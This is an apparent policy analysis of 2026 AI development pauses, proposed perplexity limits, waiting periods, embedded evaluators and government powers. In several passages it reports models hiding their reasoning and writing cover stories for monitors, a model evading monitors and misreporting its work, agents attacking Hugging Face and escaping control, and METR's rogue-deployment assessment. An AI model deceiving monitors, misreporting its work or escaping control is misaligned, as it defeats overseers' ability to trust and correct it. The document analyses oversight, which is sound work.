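News reports often merged Anthropic's hold on releases with its six-week training delay. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train, and the hold on releases has no end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model and then applies the six weeks to it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a paused release and, in the next sentence, postponed training. Readers could easily conclude that a finished model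 would go on sale six weeks late.

#### Pretraining

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay to pretraining. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic had fairly concrete plans for the extra time. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was improving its reinforcement learning environments and replacing outside software with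 its own. Before it trains the model, Anthropic needs to know how hard it would now be to steal the weights, and these figures show only that the effort is large.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

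Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider can check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The one piece of independent support is Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on October 26, which had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blog's writer accepts that Anthropic did move something on its schedule. But the prospectus also makes the November announcement seem less newsworthy, and it can't show whether the work done in the extra time was enough.

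#### Release and internal use

Anthropic put general releases on hold for a more specific reason. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic can therefore test whether that reason still applies by attacking the improved classifiers and measuring how often they fail.

The hold did not stop all of Anthropic's launches that autumn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company continued to update its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. New versions of both came out on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so either the hold began later or it did not cover those models.

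The limit on internal use addressed a risk that remains when a developer only pauses release. Anthropic staged access within the company, so some employees could still use the model while testing continued and Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work. The wait is also limited as a checkpoint because it ends after 14 days regardless of the test results. It could still be valuable if evaluators use the time and Anthropic is willing to extend it when the results are bad.

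### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

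The sources worried especially about monitoring. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

Two dozen is a large number of sources for a story of this kind, but it doesn't show what share of the staff agree, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills does not give the test results behind the fears, so outsiders can't judge how often the models misbehaved or under what conditions. The claims fit some of the published evidence. OpenAI had reported that Astra could sometimes get past its monitors when instructed to try. The sources describe models writing cover stories without such instructions, which is worse because it would undermine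 the monitoring that both companies now depend on.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned the pretraining delay. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that their company has unreleased models it cannot yet show to be safe.

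The decisions are mixed evidence on whether executives put profits first. OpenAI gave up a finished product just before its developer conference, and Anthropic accepted a four-month delay to Mythos. But OpenAI also announced, while the assessment was still under way, that it intended to release Astra broadly.

Some insiders favor keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through particular products, such as ones for science or business. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping models internal would prevent misuse by the public, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

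### Did written thresholds do the stopping?

Only one of the 2026 holds, the August pause on Astra work, clearly began because of a written threshold, but that threshold did not determine how much of the work stopped. OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new security requirements. It had begun to define those requirements only after the July incident, so it was still working out the conditions for resuming the paused work during the hold.

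Incidents prompted the July and September pauses. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's alignment standard, though the company's framework has no capability threshold for honesty or for staying within instructions. Amodei describes Anthropic's autumn holds as voluntary. Mythos raised concerns mainly about cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold.

Judgment had an advantage over listed thresholds in these cases. A developer that acted only on thresholds might have released GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody had written one for a model that misreports its own work. No list will cover every fault in a new model, so developers need the freedom to stop for reasons they did not foresee.

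The same freedom is more troubling when a company decides to start again. OpenAI resumed training when it was confident, and Anthropic will begin pretraining when it is satisfied. A company could keep full discretion over when to stop and still say, at the start of each hold, what result would end it, so that outsiders could compare the actual result with that promise. For the hold on releases, Anthropic might state the highest failure rate it would accept from its misuse classifiers under expert attack.

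Anthropic removed most of its duty to pause in February and held back models several times in the same year. These holds lasted weeks or a few months, and Anthropic was among the leading companies throughout, so they are weak evidence about what it would do if a pause meant losing that position for good. They therefore give only limited support to the argument that the written duty was unnecessary. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out.

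The holds were also too short for the slowest kinds of evidence. A company can repair its networks, extend its monitoring and retrain a classifier in two to six weeks. But a six-month laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices would not have fit into any of these holds, including Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos.

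## Could competing developers agree on common limits?

A company that held its models back during a six-month laboratory trial would probably fall behind rivals that didn't wait, and it would do little to reduce the danger from their models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with their next model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 percent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1 percent, the combined chance falls only to about 20 percent. If all three do, it falls to about 3 percent.

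A careful company may not know whether its competitors are being equally careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. They add that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

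Whether a common limit could hold depends on what each developer would do if it expected the others to comply. In a simple example, two developers each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a developer that holds back while the other races scores 0. If racing while the other holds back scores 2, each developer would rather keep the limit as long as it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to keep it. Better information might then be enough to sustain the limit. If racing alone scores 4, each developer gains by breaking the limit even when it is certain that the other will comply, so the limit needs penalties.

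OpenAI has proposed shared measurements and standards, which could work if developers mainly lack information about one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law, which makes more sense if some developers would cheat.

### OpenAI's proposed measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the measure on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. To predict text, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a better model gives more to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the model's average error over a text of *N* tokens:

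log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*,

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token at that position. Perplexity itself is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these are perplexities of 2.48 and 2.14. The difference compounds with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the newer model gives the correct text a probability about three million times as high (*e* to the power of 0.15 × 100).

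| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

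OpenAI runs this test on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and he warns that OpenAI may not be testing for it today. The main attraction of a limit on perplexity is that it restricts general ability, so it could stop a model whose dangers nobody has identified. A capability threshold for cyberattacks, by contrast, works only if someone has thought of cyberattacks and built a test for them.

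The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not the proposed limit. Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies a concrete achievement that would let developers go past it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He gives no number for the limit, but it would have to be above 0.70 to take effect before the abilities he expects appear, since scores fall as models improve.

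Altman and Brockman also want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder over the same period, as models get better at recognizing tests and current methods of auditing alignment become less reliable.

Pachocki is in a hurry because AI may soon improve pretraining itself. When OpenAI began giving unsolved mathematics problems to the model that scored 0.76, solutions came one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He acknowledges that pretraining research depends more than mathematics on experiments, which take time and computing power however clever the researcher is. He attributes most of OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research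 and investment, and a smaller part to automation.

### How well does perplexity track danger?

Perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect the progress that perplexity misses.

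Mowshowitz also doubts that the lower score explains the results in mathematics. Nearly everything about AI models has improved over the same period, so many measures would show the same pattern.

Error per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models make the same total error, 200 nats (about 289 bits), on a 1,000-byte text. A model whose software splits the text into 250 tokens scores 0.80 nats per token, while one whose software splits it into 200 scores 1.00, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing the error by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, and both models score about 0.29 bits per byte.

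This may affect OpenAI's own series too, because OpenAI changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz cautions that the chart may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

Bits per byte can't correct for differences in models' training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model trained mostly on books. A common test would need a varied set of texts that no company had used in training, so an outside body would probably have to keep them secret.

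Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI gave permission, and the scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokens. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider use. Two willing companies can therefore use the measure, but outsiders can't repeat the test without the data.

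A limit would also change how companies might game the score. On an ordinary benchmark, a company might train on the answers to raise its score, but a company near a limit would want to lower it. It could leave code out of pretraining and teach it later, so that the model does badly on OpenAI's dataset but well for customers. A varied test would catch that, but not a company that stopped pretraining just short of the limit and used the saved computing power for reinforcement learning.

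Later limits would be harder to set than the first. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-4 would be 0.31 above it and the mathematics model 0.16, roughly half as far. Halving the distance again would take a model to 0.68. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in ability near the floor, so evenly spaced limits would allow a bigger jump each time.

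Despite these faults, perplexity can give a warning long before employees use a model, and Pachocki expects it to stay informative as models become too capable for existing tests to measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls it a natural metric for limits. Like Epoch's index, though, it is better used to trigger a review than to declare a model safe.

Perplexity is less suited to OpenAI's other principle, under which Altman and Brockman want to cap how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show how a model compares with a person, so the cap would need another measure. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a system they could not understand, even if it were perfectly aligned. The cap could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman calls the principle a high-level idea whose details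 will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Amodei's case for a slower frontier

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed this in September for two reasons. First, AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

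Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown when others called for one in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about such dangers by studying them. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

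His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in this order. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's second essay, in November, turned the plan into principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes them. Companies would have to assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model, when they begin to use it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to society. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory.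 The principles also include a waiting period and a power to stop training or deployment when a model reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

That last power would make a capability checkpoint part of the law. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them. The law would also have to specify whether the agency or the company bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive.

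Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A cap is simpler to apply, since a regulator can count chips and hours without testing the model. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that better algorithms reduce the computing power a given capability requires. If developers use each unit of computing three times as efficiently every year, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Capability thresholds avoid this problem but depend on tests that tend to become too easy as models improve.

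### How would a waiting period work?

Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successor. He distinguishes AI that helps researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds the next one without human involvement. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study each model first. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.

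During the wait, researchers would still have the older model. If the new model would make their work twice as fast, a 90-day wait costs them 45 days, because the new model would have done 90 days of the older one's work in 45. If it would make the work ten times as fast, the wait costs 81 days. In general, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

where *s* is the speed-up from the new model. The rule is therefore cheap while AI is only a modest help, and costs nearly its full length when AI does most of the work. That suits its purpose. It also limits how often AI can improve itself. If each generation has to wait 90 days before it works on the next, there can be at most about four generations a year.

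Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after each new model, which would allow up to 26 models a year. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost absurdly small. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to at most 84 days. Under the legal minimum that Amodei proposes, they would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September. The wait Anthropic has adopted is therefore probably too short to make a real difference, though the proposed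 minimum could.

Developers could also avoid the rule by improving their models in small steps. If the waiting period applies only to a "much more capable" model, a developer could train ten models, each slightly better than the last, and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the most recent one that completed a waiting period.

A legal waiting period that ended regardless of the test results, like Anthropic's 14 days, would not be much of a checkpoint, so the agency would have to use its power to extend it. An understaffed agency might let most models through without learning much about them.

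### An agreement or a law?

Amodei published his second essay hours before Altman and Brockman published theirs. Both proposals would require more safety evidence as capability rises, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step toward a common measure. They differ mainly on who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that companies agree on and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI has also not said who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

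A voluntary agreement could start sooner. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in September that companies should work on standards while legislators drafted a law, because laws take time and AI advances quickly. But he does not think self-regulation is enough, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. One holdout could also release the others from a conditional promise. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same.

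Competition law is a further obstacle to a private agreement. Antitrust authorities normally try to prevent companies from jointly delaying better products. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa says he means competition rules. OpenAI's plan seems to carry more of this legal risk than Amodei's, because it calls for rivals to commit to a shared limit on development. A law that imposed the same limit would not require an agreement between companies. A company also takes less legal risk by publishing its own perplexity scores than by agreeing to stop at a certain score.

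The US government probably could not impose such limits under existing law. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no federal statute mentions capability caps or frontier training runs. Officials would have to stretch emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has read narrowly, or the Defense Production Act. Nobody has used either to control the pace of a technology. This is one reader's analysis, but it fits Amodei's decision to ask Congress for a new law.

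Anthropic's lobbying complicates Amodei's case. In October it became known that the company had drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, according to Diario TI. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever the essays propose.

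### Would limits help China?

The limits could give China the lead if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Losing the full length of two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead.

Amodei would protect the lead by slowing China down through restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. This argument supports a limited number of waits better than a slowdown of a year or two, which could outlast the lead unless the restrictions also slowed China considerably.

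A longer slowdown would therefore need some agreement with China. According to 24 Chasa, Amodei describes several levels of cooperation, from a ban on clearly dangerous uses, through joint testing before release and limits on self-improvement, to a broad slowdown or pause. He thinks a broad slowdown or pause is unlikely soon because each side would struggle to confirm that the other was complying.

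His plan also asks China to cooperate while the United States withholds chips from it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the September proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Export controls may allow time for domestic limits, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust international ones. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

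### Too much control, or too little?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that the rules would protect the companies that helped write them. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that large laboratories can afford many lawyers and would shut newer competitors out of the market. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

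Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would never deal with it. But a company trying to catch up would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period itself should not favor incumbents. It applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, so the leader would usually have to wait first. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss, since an agency that can block a training run could favor one company or give in to political pressure. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow clear procedures. Courts could then review those decisions, but review alone would not make the agency competent or independent.

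Häggström makes the opposite complaint, that slowing down is not enough. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop. If nobody knows which level of capability is catastrophic, a slower pace only means reaching it later. Amodei replies that slowing down lowers the risk if researchers can use the time to learn where the edge is, or how to build a model that stays away from it, and he believes current models make such research possible.

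Amodei also considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the world would lose AI's benefits. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every country joined it. An answer would separate his doubts that a pause could work from his belief that companies should build the technology anyway.

### Where the other companies and the US government stand

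Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI joined Altman in supporting Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto, whose list of supporters includes nobody from Meta. Their support commits them to little. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release. Amodei's waiting period would do almost the opposite, restricting a company's own research while letting customers use the model. Google's four releases in the autumn suggest that endorsing slower frontier development did not stop it from competing, though they don't show that it ignored safety.

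Microsoft has gone further than Google or Anthropic on OpenAI's proposal by publishing a score. Mowshowitz urges Anthropic to do the same, though he notes that securities law may prevent it from doing so until December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

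President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. His administration has since supported some voluntary measures. Altman says that laboratories agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and he wants them to discuss perplexity as part of that work. The companies could use the accord to negotiate a first limit. Amodei's proposal needs Congress to act, because only Congress could make the limit binding on a company that refused to join.

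## Who can verify the evidence and stop an expansion?

A limit on AI development works only if someone can tell when a developer has reached it and can make the developer stop. That takes the power to see the evidence, to judge whether it is good enough, and to block the expansion if it isn't. A developer's leadership has all three powers, but hardly anyone else does.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report without the power to block deployment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and updated its review to cover the changes. The criticism could improve the report, but METR could not have held back Claude Opus 4.6, which customers had been using for months.

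### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now work as embedded evaluators at Anthropic. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

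Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it assesses whether its models remain easy to monitor after major algorithmic advances. METR may find that hard to confirm without seeing the architecture, so this limit on its access could matter for safety.

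Only METR has the highest level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also planned a middle tier, whose members would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

Within three weeks of the announcement, METR published reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came from a separate project that began well before the embedded program. The separate project lasted 11 weeks.

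### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Mowshowitz reproduces many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |
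| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

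Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

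OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned in conversation, Apollo can say so in its report.

Recent dismissals may make employees less willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but employees' fear of speaking could weaken an assessment even if its written terms are generous.

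Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission for a capability checkpoint, because an assessor may find that a monitor works well without learning whether OpenAI switches it on for every run, which it failed to do in July.

### METR's pilot across four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their internal models with METR for its pilot risk assessment, published in May 2026. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote one public report.

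METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means (the harmful actions they could carry out), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

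The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company approved information for publication, it could leave without METR disclosing that it had. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn and been left out of the public one. METR also contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. METR discloses these compromises and says it designed the pilot partly around the need to keep good relations with the companies.

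### How much assurance does an audit give?

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the baseline they recommend for frontier AI in general. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system.
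- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risk across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would take still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

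Suppose a company claims its models have never tried to subvert it during internal use. An auditor with little access would read the company's summary of its monitoring. With more access, the auditor could search the records and interview the people who run the monitors. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the company hadn't deleted or withheld relevant records.

METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than the access in most earlier work, although Brundage and colleagues did not grade it. Transluce's six-week review was much narrower, covering one set of tests. Neither could rule out a determined effort to mislead the assessors, so both still require some trust in the company.

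Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An audit of a company's monitoring would expire if the company rebuilt its training system, even if the auditor had signed it a week earlier. Several of them work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems well, but they also stand to benefit from demand for the audits.

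### What can governments stop?

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over release. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

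But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission would usually act on a model that people were already using. The Act's rules apply to models on the European market, so a model that an American company used only for its own research would probably fall outside them. The Commission also has no express power to halt a training run.

American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report serious incidents, and send the state a summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety protocols and incident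 reports. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's permission before it trains, uses or releases a model.

A state can enforce only the commitments a company makes in its legal filing, which may be weaker than those in its voluntary policy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law describes Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as signs of an emerging consensus. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, is less sure that they fit together. Khan notes that the existing state laws, voluntary commitments and European code do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

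Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers agree to share. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. In about half of attempts, an attacker who combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over the systems the agent could reach. CAISI had early access to the product but did this attack testing after release, too late for the findings to affect the decision to launch.

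An executive order in June 2026 and the White House accord in September both kept federal checks voluntary. Under the accord, six companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord has no legal force, so the government can't use it to stop a model. The White House can still apply informal pressure, as it did when it objected to wider access to Claude Mythos Preview.

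Courts might reach further, because an order to change a company's practices could cover testing and training as well as release. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

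The requested order is a more important part of the case than the fines, which would hardly matter on their own. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a requested penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though the court could count violations in other ways.

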